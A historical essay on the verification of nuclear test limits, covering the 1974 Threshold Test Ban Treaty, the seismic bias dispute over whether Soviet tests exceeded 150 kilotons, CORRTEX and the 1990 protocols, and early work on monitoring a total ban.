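The clearest statement of how the limit compared with detection capability comes from a secret 1975 memorandum by Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Threshold Test Ban/PNE Negotiations* described 150 kilotons as "considerably higher than the current limit of our detection capability". Iklé was arguing for one way of treating peaceful nuclear explosions, and he listed among its advantages that it would provide an explanation for the high limit on weapon tests. A year after the summit, he was still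 looking for a defensible reason for the number. His agency was sceptical about the treaty, but he was writing to Kissinger, who had negotiated it, and had no reason to misstate something Kissinger knew.

Peaceful nuclear explosions are another possible reason for the high limit. Both governments had programmes for using nuclear explosions in engineering, for example to release natural gas or dig canals. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted that a threshold at magnitude 4.5, if it applied to peaceful explosions too, would rule out nearly all the uses that interested either side, while one at 5.75 would permit many. Before Kissinger's March trip, Iklé had warned in *Your Moscow Trip* that a peaceful explosions programme might be incompatible even with a low threshold ban. But the Soviet delegation wanted the treaty not to cover peaceful explosions at all, in which case it would not have needed a high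 limit on weapon tests to protect them. The American programme was almost dead. A high limit was therefore convenient for peaceful explosions, but they were probably not the reason it was chosen.

One technical remark in the March memorandum could support a higher limit on verification grounds. Soft rock does not go deep enough to contain explosions of around 140 kilotons, so tests that large must take place in hard rock, which lets seismologists convert magnitude to yield more reliably. Near magnitude 4.5, the rock might be hard or soft, and the yield could vary by a factor of ten. This makes a low limit harder to verify, but nobody in these documents used it to argue for 150 kilotons. By Lodal's figures, seismologists could identify even a soft-rock test at 50 kilotons, and data on the geology of the test sites would have removed much of the ambiguity about yield.

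The weapons agencies' wishes and the need for a result at the summit explain the high limit better than seismology does. No released document explains why the limit was 150 kilotons rather than 100 or 200. The negotiators may simply have bargained over round numbers.

### What verification did shape

Concern about verification had much more influence on the treaty's other terms. Eisenhower's 1960 proposal had set its limit by seismic magnitude, and the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do the same in 1974. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw several drawbacks. Because seismic signals vary with their path through the Earth, a government could not be sure what magnitude its own test would register abroad and might break the treaty by accident. They also expected Soviet testers to test right up to the limit while American testers stayed cautiously below it. A magnitude limit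 would also give testers a reason to muffle large explosions.

A yield limit avoids some of these problems but is harder to monitor, because the monitoring side must work out the yield from the seismic magnitude. Nixon therefore agreed to one only on the condition that the Soviet Union supply adequate geological information and confine its weapon tests to specific sites.

The treaty's protocol met both conditions. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, explained its terms at the hearings printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977):

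- Each side tests weapons only at designated sites and gives the other the sites' boundaries and geology.
- For each geologically distinct testing area, it reports the yield, date, time, depth and position of two tests, so that the other side can calibrate its instruments.
- After every later test, it reports the position.

Calibration corrects for differences in rock between test areas. If seismologists know the true yields of two explosions in an area, they can compare them with the recorded magnitudes and adjust the formula for estimating yield there. The protocol called for calibration tests as close to 150 kilotons as possible, because accurate estimates would matter most near the limit.

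Beyond the data exchange, each party relied on its own instruments and promised not to interfere with the other's. A party could also ask questions about a suspicious test, but the treaty provided for no inspectors at the weapon test sites. The two governments would exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty. Iklé said at a White House briefing in May 1976 that they had not yet done so (White House, *Press Conference of Fred Ikle*, 1976). Meanwhile, American seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields without the information that the negotiators had thought necessary.

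The uncertainty also made officials tolerate small errors. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, and a test planned for just under 150 kilotons may come out slightly over. Nixon's June decision allowed for up to two "unintended and slight" breaches a year, and the two governments came to share the understanding that one or two such breaches would not count as violations.

Quotas by size would also have been hard to verify. The Soviet government had proposed limiting the number of tests between an upper and a lower threshold. Lodal had warned that a simple quota was impossible to verify, because a country can set off several bombs at once, as the United States had done. Counting total magnitude instead would encourage countries to muffle their explosions and be hard to check precisely. Timerbaev remembered that Soviet diplomats also saw that their own agencies' descending scale would require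 stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

At the summit, Brezhnev offered to replace specific quotas with a promise to keep the number of tests to a minimum, and the treaty includes that promise, which had little force. When a reporter asked in 1976 why the American testing budget was rising from $212 million to an estimated $256 million, an official answered that the principle of minimum testing did not oblige the United States to test less.

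### The delay until March 1976

The limit was to take effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Nixon had decided in June that the treaty should not come into force before January 1976, giving the agencies until then to finish their essential tests above 100 kilotons. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted six months more. British officials also had reason to prefer a delay, because they needed about two years to finish testing a new warhead.

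According to the American memorandum of their meeting in Moscow, Gromyko pressed Kissinger for 1 January and argued that a later date would undermine the treaty's authority. Kissinger held out for July, which the testing agencies had requested but which was later than Nixon's decision required. The date in the treaty is almost exactly halfway between the two. The delay was meant to let weapon designers carry out large tests before they became illegal. None of these papers gives the time needed to set up monitoring as a reason for it.

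Kissinger and Gromyko also discussed whether the limit might later be lowered. The Americans had drafted a clause for a review after five years that would expressly cover the yield limit, and Kissinger offered to specify that the limit could only be lowered. Gromyko called the wording "a kind of mine planted under the agreement" and asked him to delete it. Kissinger agreed, on the understanding that either side could still raise the matter. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had thought a high limit would be ridiculed unless it came with a firm commitment to lower thresholds. The treaty commits the parties to continue negotiating towards a complete ban, but Kissinger refused to set a deadline for one.

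### The critics

On his return, Nixon presented the treaty as "another major step toward bringing the arms race under control", according to the U.S. State Department. The Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for the 1963 treaty, opposed this one and called it "worse than nothing" (FAS, 1974). Its speakers at a press conference included Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, and Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of the arms control agency under Kennedy and Johnson.

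The federation had assumed that any threshold would be no higher than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It argued that monitors could now identify explosions of about 2 kilotons in hard rock, so verification problems could not justify a limit of 150 kilotons. For more than a decade the United States had said that verification was the only obstacle to a total ban, yet it had now agreed to a limit far above the level it could verify. The federation favoured a total ban and chose an optimistic figure for identification, but the secret memoranda show that officials agreed that verification problems did not justify the limit.

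It also argued that a threshold is harder to police than a total ban, because monitors must measure an explosion's size as well as identify it. The calibration tests would not entirely solve this, because the Soviet Union could report a 300-kiloton explosion as 150 kilotons and so mislead seismologists about the size of every later test. This objection is strong for large tests, which are easy to identify but difficult to measure. For tests of a kiloton or less, a total ban is harder to police, because it forbids explosions that distant stations may miss.

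The federation was only partly right that the treaty mostly prevented tests neither side intended to conduct. By Timerbaev's figures, the United States conducted seven tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union conducted 18, so the treaty would end a kind of test that had been fairly common. But Timerbaev also wrote that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s, and the delay gave them time for more large tests.

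Many members of Congress shared the federation's doubts. In a September memorandum, *Verification Panel Meeting on PNEs, September 28, 1974*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974) reported complaints that the threshold was too high, that nothing justified the March 1976 date, and that the treatment of peaceful explosions was a serious loophole. The critics also disliked that other countries had no way to join. At the summit, Kissinger had resisted letting them join because the United States would have had to share its test-site data with every new member.

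### Closing the loophole for peaceful explosions

The treaty limited only weapon tests and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Without that agreement, either country could have tested a large weapon and called it a peaceful explosion. India had described its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as peaceful. Inspecting the result could not easily settle such a claim, because a device that can dig a canal can also serve as a weapon.

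Kissinger told Gromyko that the United States would not ratify the treaty until the two sides had closed the loophole for peaceful nuclear explosions. Gromyko feared that the Americans would then drag out the talks to stop the Soviet programme. Kissinger replied that 150 kilotons was enough for most engineering projects, and that the Soviet Union had exceeded it in only about four to six peaceful explosions in the previous three years. He also wanted geological data and observers for explosions below the limit. Because peaceful explosions took place away from the test sites, in rock for which seismic measurements had not been calibrated, he expected estimates of their yield to be uncertain by a factor of two or three.

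When the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials, met in September, some agencies wanted to ban peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Kissinger reminded them that Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed to examine whether inspectors could distinguish larger peaceful explosions from weapon tests. The Soviet Union was planning a canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers, and explosions of 400 to 600 kilotons would be the most efficient way to dig it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained that excavation devices could be made very "clean", producing little of their energy by fission, which would help to distinguish them from practical weapons. But inspectors would have to collect molten rock and analyse its radioactivity. They would also have to check how deep each device lay, because a shallow 300-kiloton explosion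 might produce no stronger a seismic signal than a well-buried 150-kiloton one. Inspecting the canal project alone would cost $5 million to $10 million.

Talks began in Moscow in October 1974. The United States proposed a limit of 100 kilotons for fully contained peaceful explosions because a Soviet presentation had indicated no plans for larger ones. The Soviet delegation opposed any limit in principle and wanted broad cooperation on peaceful explosions instead, according to the Ford Library's *Threshold Test Ban/Peaceful Nuclear Explosives*, a briefing paper for President Ford. In March 1976 Sonnenfeldt told a Soviet diplomat that the talks were "going nowhere fast", according to the U.S. State Department. The talks continued past the date the weapons limit was due to take effect, and the two governments reached a tentative understanding that neither would test above the limit in the meantime.

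On 28 May 1976 Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. It applies the 150-kiloton limit to every individual peaceful explosion outside the weapon test sites, so a country gains no extra yield by calling a weapon test peaceful. Iklé had recommended this solution the year before, partly because it made the analysis of molten rock unnecessary. In return, the Soviet Union could set off several devices together, with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons.

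Group explosions needed observers because distant seismometers measure only the combined yield. They cannot show whether a 500-kiloton signal came from five legal devices or from one illegal device among several small ones. The rules depend on the total:

| Combined yield | Verification |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | exchange of information, with more detail required as the yield rises |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | more detailed information, and observers if both sides agree |
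| Above 150 kilotons | observers and their instruments, as of right |

The number of observers ranged from about half a dozen for a small project to 22 for one with 15 holes, depending on the number of devices and holes. Soviet negotiators feared that American measuring instruments might contain listening devices, and the Americans feared that Soviet technicians would damage the instruments while checking them. The two sides agreed that the observers would bring two identical sets, and the hosts would choose one to take apart and leave the other for the measurements. The hosts would also take any photographs, using instant cameras supplied by the observers.

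In 1963 the Soviet government had rejected even the handful of inspections that Kennedy would have accepted. It now gave foreign observers a right to attend some explosions on its territory. This concession was limited, because observers would attend only explosions that the host had announced, at a known place and time, whereas the inspectors of 1963 would have searched for secret ones. But negotiators had now agreed in writing where observers could go and what they could measure, the kind of detail that the two sides had left unsettled in 1963.

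Ford submitted both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. At the hearings the following year, Habib defended them as steps towards a comprehensive ban and pointed to the data exchange and the observers as precedents. He argued that rejecting the treaties would cast doubt on American good faith and might allow larger tests to resume. This was a reasonable case for keeping the limit, but it did not address the complaint that the limit was far too high. Habib also told the senators that if a Soviet test came close to 150 kilotons, the United States could not be certain whether it had exceeded the limit. The Senate did not consent to the treaties until 1990.

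## 1974 to 1990: the dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world can detect an explosion of that size, and seismologists can easily identify it as a nuclear test. Verifying the limit was harder, because the United States had to distinguish a permitted test of 140 kilotons from a banned one of 160 using measurements made thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Most of the seismologists who published on the question concluded that the largest Soviet tests were at or near the limit, and that the US government was misjudging the rock beneath the Soviet test sites.

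### One magnitude, two yields

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that the United States converted magnitudes to yields with a formula fitted to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the constants secret. Murphy's published formula for Nevada is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. For Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, Richards and Zavales quote a formula from 1992:

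m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(150), or 6.08. An analyst who knew only the magnitude and used the Nevada formula, magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(yield), would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Balapan formula |
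|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | about 10 kilotons | about 2.5 kilotons |
| 5.68 | 150 kilotons | about 44 kilotons |
| 6.08 | about 470 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

In 1960 Eisenhower proposed a threshold of magnitude 4.75. It would have let the United States test bombs about four times as large as the Soviet Union could test at Balapan, though nobody knew this when the Soviet delegation accepted the threshold. Under the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit, a Soviet test had to stay below about 44 kilotons, or magnitude 5.68, to look legal to an analyst using the Nevada formula.

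Both formulas are averages that seismologists worked out years after the treaty, and individual explosions scatter around them. The Nevada formula also applies to one kind of rock, wet tuff. The figure of 470 kilotons is therefore a rough indication of the error, not an official estimate of any actual test.

The error comes from the rock deep below the test sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the crust is stretching and the rock beneath is unusually hot, possibly partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and rigid, so more of the energy gets through and distant stations record a stronger signal. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude between two sites the bias. It is 0.4 units at 150 kilotons by the two formulas above.

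Earlier explosions had shown that seismic signals could be stronger elsewhere than from explosions of the same yield in Nevada. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter said he did not accept the report because it lacked supporting details, but Richards and Zavales think it was about right. In 1961 the 3-kiloton GNOME explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than the 5-kiloton LOGAN test in Nevada had. In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. Because the United States knew the true yield, the discrepancy could only come from the method.

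### The correction of 1977

The two governments began observing the limit on 31 March 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out two underground tests that July. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told President Ford that the final yield estimates would take several weeks, because some seismic tapes had taken sixty days to arrive from distant stations. According to Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the United States had told Moscow in a note that it would keep to the limit and expected the Soviet Union to do the same.

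The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests soon reported several Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 a panel of scientific advisers to the office agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed a correction for the bias. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

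Evernden and Marsh give the correction as 0.2 magnitude units, although the evidence presented at the time supported at least 0.4 for Kazakhstan. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude of 6.08 in the example leaves 5.88, which the Nevada formula converts to about 260 kilotons. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would therefore still have looked like a serious violation. The panel's caution reduced the chance that the United States would miss a violation, but made false accusations almost certain if the Soviet Union tested close to 150 kilotons.

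Conservative critics thought the correction was too large. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, alleges that the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a new method that halved their estimates, so that the Soviet Union would appear to be complying. Evernden and Marsh also thought the size of the correction was political, and called it a decision "by bureaucratic fiat", but they thought it was too small. They had much better evidence on the geology than the conservative critics did.

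The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared Soviet tests at the same site with each other. Their signals pass through the same rock, so the comparison holds whatever the geological bias is. The largest tests after 1978 seemed to be about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. If the later ones were legal, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation did not believe.

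The magnitudes did rise, from a maximum of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 in later years. By the Balapan formula, magnitude 5.8 is only about 63 kilotons, so the case for Soviet compliance implies that the Soviet Union began with small tests. This is easier to believe because a country that had just finished its large tests had less reason to go straight to the limit. The director of the Livermore laboratory testified in 1987 that the United States had gathered the data it needed for its next large warheads in high-yield tests just before the treaty took effect, and that it normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

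The foundation also argued that the Soviet Union would hardly have deployed its new missiles without testing their warheads well above 150 kilotons. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, pointed out that it had probably done so legally. Before 1976 there were five explosions of magnitude 6.4 to 6.5 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site. American intelligence, using evidence other than seismic records, estimated the yields of the new warheads at 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for the five explosions, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 gave yields of 300 to 500 kilotons.

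### The case for a larger correction

Seismologists could check the correction by using surface waves instead of P-waves. The hot rock under Nevada barely weakens long surface waves, so the same formula for estimating yield works for explosions in hard rock almost anywhere. Evernden and Marsh applied it to 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-waves gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.2 left a clear gap, but the two sets of yields agreed with corrections of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Kazakhstan.

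Another check used the travel times of P-waves, because hot rock both slows and weakens them. Soviet bulletins had for decades published arrival times at a station near the Kazakh test site, and Evernden used them to calculate a bias of 0.45 there. A third method, based on the mix of frequencies in the signal, reportedly gave 0.35, but Evernden and Marsh considered it less reliable because it depended on assumptions about the explosion.

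They also compared the two countries' patterns of testing. With no correction, the Soviet Union seemed to have concentrated its early underground tests around 100 kilotons and conducted none between 10 and 14 kilotons. With a correction of about 0.4, the pattern looked much like the American one, which included many small tests. This comparison is weaker evidence than the seismic checks because it depends on the assumption that Soviet designers worked the same way as American ones.

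Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest Soviet tests after 1976 had estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh thought the excess probably came from some detail of the rock or a small error in the formula, but they allowed that the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit. They saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The two governments had also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. According to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, the United States decided to test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons, so an ordinary error in predicting the yield could have put an American test over the limit.

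Livermore reached a similar conclusion. Michael May, a former director, wrote that the laboratory's internal studies had found no evidence of Soviet cheating, and Roger Batzel, then the director, repeated this to Congress in 1985. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had opposed limits on testing since the 1950s, so it had no institutional reason to clear the Soviet Union. Its judgement is therefore more persuasive than that of scientists who favoured a ban.

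*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes beyond the evidence in claiming that officials knew the accusations were false when they first made them. The seismologists had published better methods before the treaty, but a panel that deliberately leaned towards high estimates could have led to the same accusations without anyone lying.

### What a factor of two means

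When the treaty was signed in 1974, American officials described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 90 percent of estimates would fall within that range. By the later convention, which uses 95 percent, the uncertainty was nearer a factor of 2.5. Under that convention, a factor of two means that if the Soviet Union set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. Only one in 40 would reach 300 or more.

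Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, made the same uncertainty sound much worse when he described it to senators in 1987. He said that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300. The range of 75 to 300 kilotons contains 95 percent of the probability, but a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less only about one time in 40.

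A government planning to cheat could not control whether random error raised or lowered the estimated yield of a test. A 300-kiloton test was as likely to look like 600 kilotons as 150, and each further test would add to the risk of a high estimate. If each of five 300-kiloton tests had an even chance of being estimated above 300 kilotons, there was a 97 percent chance that at least one would be. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty partly for this reason. They expected to notice a series of tests above the limit and thought that a single violation would bring little military advantage.

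This argument does not apply to systematic error, which affects every test at a site in the same direction. If the United States had corrected too much for the hot rock under Nevada, it would have underestimated every Soviet test, and repetition would not have exposed the mistake. The actual correction was too small, so the United States overestimated Soviet yields. To reduce systematic error, seismologists needed Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty would have supplied the yields of past tests once both governments ratified it, but the United States would not ratify it without better verification.

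In June 1988 William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Burns treated the uncertainty of the measurements as evidence of a violation. That uncertainty was a reason to improve the measurements, but it did not make a violation likely.

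### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment studied the matter at the request of three congressional committees and published its findings in May 1988. It concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions of less than 1 kiloton and identify those of about 1 kiloton, provided that nobody tried to hide them. The United States could monitor only larger tests with confidence, because it also had to account for attempts to hide them.

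| Size of test | What monitoring would require |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Distant stations and other national technical means |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Stations inside the Soviet Union, rules for large chemical explosions, and restrictions that make decoupling harder |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Better methods of identification, since stations might detect muffled tests without being able to identify them |

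Most experts thought a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons, though estimates ranged from 1 to 10. They disagreed about both the technology and how much confidence a government needed.

Decoupling was the main worry below 10 kilotons. Hiding a test behind an earthquake had become less plausible. A seismic array in Norway once recorded a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union and, about a minute later, a half-kiloton Soviet nuclear test. The unfiltered record showed only the earthquake, but the explosion stood out when analysts filtered out the low frequencies.

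For measuring yields, the office thought that a factor of two understated what seismologists could do. They could combine P-waves with surface waves and with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. If each method has an uncertainty factor of two and the errors are independent, the combined factor is:

F = 2^(1/√n)

where n is the number of methods. Two methods give 1.6 and three give 1.5. This averaging reduces only the random error. The office estimated that calibrating the Soviet site would lower the factor to about 1.3, the same as in Nevada.

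The office found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about the same number of American tests above the limit. Some high estimates are unavoidable when a country tests close to the limit, since about half the estimates of a 150-kiloton test will exceed 150. All the estimates, Soviet and American, were consistent at the 90 percent confidence level with yields of 150 kilotons or less. The office concluded that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing the limit.

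Administration witnesses told a House committee that the report was flawed. When the committee asked for technical evidence, they supplied none, and the chairman rebuked them in a foreword to the published hearing.

### Measuring from the next hole

The administration's preferred solution was an on-site method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). It is a hydrodynamic method, meaning that it measures the shock wave close to the explosion, where the rock behaves almost like a fluid. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explained that the shock wave initially expands faster when the explosion is larger.

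Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable and short-circuits it at the point of contact. Instruments at the surface measure how quickly the remaining cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that rate and the properties of the rock.

The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, based on four experiments in Nevada. That figure was for kinds of rock American testers already knew, a condition officials often left out in public. For a test of about 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts must also choose which few milliseconds of the record to use. For the 62-kiloton PILEDRIVER test in granite, one interval gave an average of 110 kilotons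 and a narrower one gave 60. Analysts could choose the better interval because they had experience with that rock.

CORRTEX required the cooperation of the country being monitored, including access for foreign staff to its test site. It could measure a test announced in advance but not find a secret one, so it was useless for verifying a total ban and of little use for a very low limit. The Soviet Union had rejected on-site measurement by 1984.

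### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Meanwhile, American scientists got seismometers onto Soviet soil, which their government had sought for decades. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July they had set up three stations around the Kazakh test site. At first the stations had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had a moratorium on testing from August 1985 to February 1987. But they measured the background noise and the strength of waves passing through local rock. In one experiment they clearly recorded a 10-ton chemical explosion from 255 kilometres away.

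In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations, and the Soviet government seemed willing to accept them, but the White House refused. That year Barker complained to senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests and were relying on extrapolation. It was a fair complaint about seismology, but the administration had turned down stations that might have supplied some of the missing data.

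### The joint experiment

American and Soviet negotiators began new talks on verification in November 1987. The following year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists attend one of its tests and take measurements.

CORRTEX cables at the Nevada test measured yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report. The State Department still said that the test complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. TASS was not impartial, and the CORRTEX readings were well within 30 percent of 140 kilotons, the accuracy CORRTEX's supporters had promised. But those readings could have counted as evidence of a violation under the reasoning American officials applied to Soviet tests.

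The Soviet Union carried out its test on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P-wave and surface-wave data to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons. They used calibration curves derived before the experiment, so they had not adjusted the method to fit this explosion.

More evidence came when Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian array had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and all four measurements fell within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. Though based on only four tests, the result supported the view that seismology could match CORRTEX at a calibrated site. Moscow had also given the United States the yields of six other Soviet tests, which the United States declined to release. A Soviet official reportedly said that Moscow had no objection to publishing them, while the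 American negotiator said that the two sides had never agreed to do so.

### Proposals for a lower limit

Some members of Congress wanted to lower the 150-kiloton limit instead of measuring compliance with it more precisely. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring stations. Negotiators from the House and the Senate dropped the provision. The House passed it again in May 1987, and senators from both parties introduced a version that would have allowed a few tests of up to 15 kilotons. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) describes these proposals and estimates that 25 to 30 stations in each country could identify even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons.

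A 1-kiloton limit would have affected weapons development far more than the 150-kiloton limit did. It would have ruled out full-power tests of the primary, the fission explosion that sets off the larger second stage of a modern strategic warhead. Evernden and Marsh inferred that primaries had yields of no more than about 10 to 20 kilotons, so the 1974 treaty let laboratories test them at full power. Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that such tests gave reasonable assurance that a complete weapon would work.

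### The protocols of 1990

The two governments agreed on new protocols in June 1990, replacing the original rules for checking compliance. Their main provisions for weapon tests, as summarised in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, depended on the planned yield:

- Above 35 kilotons, the other side could carry out an on-site inspection.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the yield by the hydrodynamic method.

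The protocols also provided for seismic monitoring. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its report to Congress on Soviet compliance, writing instead that "past evidence suggested" a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

The Senate consented unanimously to both the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. Since the limit first took effect, the United States had carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October, before the treaties entered into force, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet weapon test under the protocols.

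### Necessary improvement or delaying tactic?

According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, distant seismic methods did not measure yields accurately enough for effective verification. Estimates of the correct bias for Kazakhstan ranged from 0.35 to 0.45, and a difference of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at 200 kilotons. The original treaty's exchange of data would have helped, but Moscow could have reported false yields, as critics had warned in 1974. The Soviet Union also contributed to the delay by refusing on-site measurements in the early 1980s.

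Calibrating seismic estimates required a few independently measured explosions at each test site, and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested using CORRTEX to measure them. Once seismologists had calibrated a site, they could have measured later tests there from a distance about as accurately as CORRTEX could, without foreign crews at every large test. The office added that small differences in random error hardly mattered for deterring cheating.

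Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration exaggerated the uncertainty in order to put off further limits. They were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the office's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But their argument is supported by Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official in the administration who himself opposed a test ban. He wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because the longer negotiators spent on a method that could not verify a total ban, the easier it would be to resist one. The refusal of the 12 seismic stations also supports their argument. On balance, calibration was needed, but the insistence on CORRTEX for every large test served mainly to delay further limits.

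Settling the dispute sooner would probably not have produced a lower limit. In July 1982 Reagan decided not to resume talks on a comprehensive ban. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats On Test Ban* (Anderson, 1982) reported that he did so because American experts lacked adequate means of catching violations. By 1987 monitoring had improved, but an administration spokesman said the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it depended on them, an objection that better seismology could not resolve.

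## 1976 to 1996: the monitoring network is designed and the ban becomes total

While American and Soviet officials argued about the 150-kiloton limit, seismologists from both countries were designing a network together in Geneva to monitor a total ban. The Swedish government had proposed the work as a way to make some progress while a treaty was out of reach, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). On 22 July 1976, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's successor, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Most of its members were seismologists, and it worked for twenty years.

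The group's mandate was narrow. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, governments asked it how seismic stations and data centres could exchange data promptly, and what facilities, procedures and money this would take. They did not ask whether the resulting system would be good enough for a treaty, the question that had caused so much trouble after 1958. Leaving that question out probably helped the group keep working when relations between its members' governments were at their worst.

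### The talks of 1977 to 1980

Treaty negotiations resumed in 1977, when Jimmy Carter became president. The Soviet government had already moved some way towards the American position on verification. Its draft treaty of November 1976 provided for voluntary inspections, according to a 1977 paper written for the Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior American national security officials. A government suspected of testing could refuse an inspection, but the refusal would itself look suspicious. During the talks the Soviet government also accepted in principle that seismic stations of an agreed design could operate on its territory, having offered only three black boxes in 1963.

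Britain joined the talks in October 1977. Leonard (2012) reports in *Comprehensive Contradiction* that the three governments had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of the text by the end of that year. In May 1978 Carter gave up on a permanent ban and told his negotiators to seek one lasting at most five years, a limit he later cut to three.

Carter was trying to satisfy the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued that American weapons would become unreliable without tests and that the Soviet Union could cheat. That summer he also decided to delay the test ban until the Senate had approved SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never approved it, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 a test ban had little chance. The talks ended in 1980. Carter had also weakened his case in January 1979 by secretly offering to help China with its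 underground tests, which some of his State Department advisers thought contradicted his public support for a ban.

Doubts about verification were therefore one of the objections, but Carter's choice of priorities did at least as much to end the talks. The paper for the Special Coordination Committee said that the smallest test the United States could verify at existing Soviet test sites, with existing Soviet practices, was "very low" in yield. The risk came from secret tests elsewhere. The paper said these might be possible at a few kilotons, but that Soviet leaders probably would not think them worth the danger of being caught.

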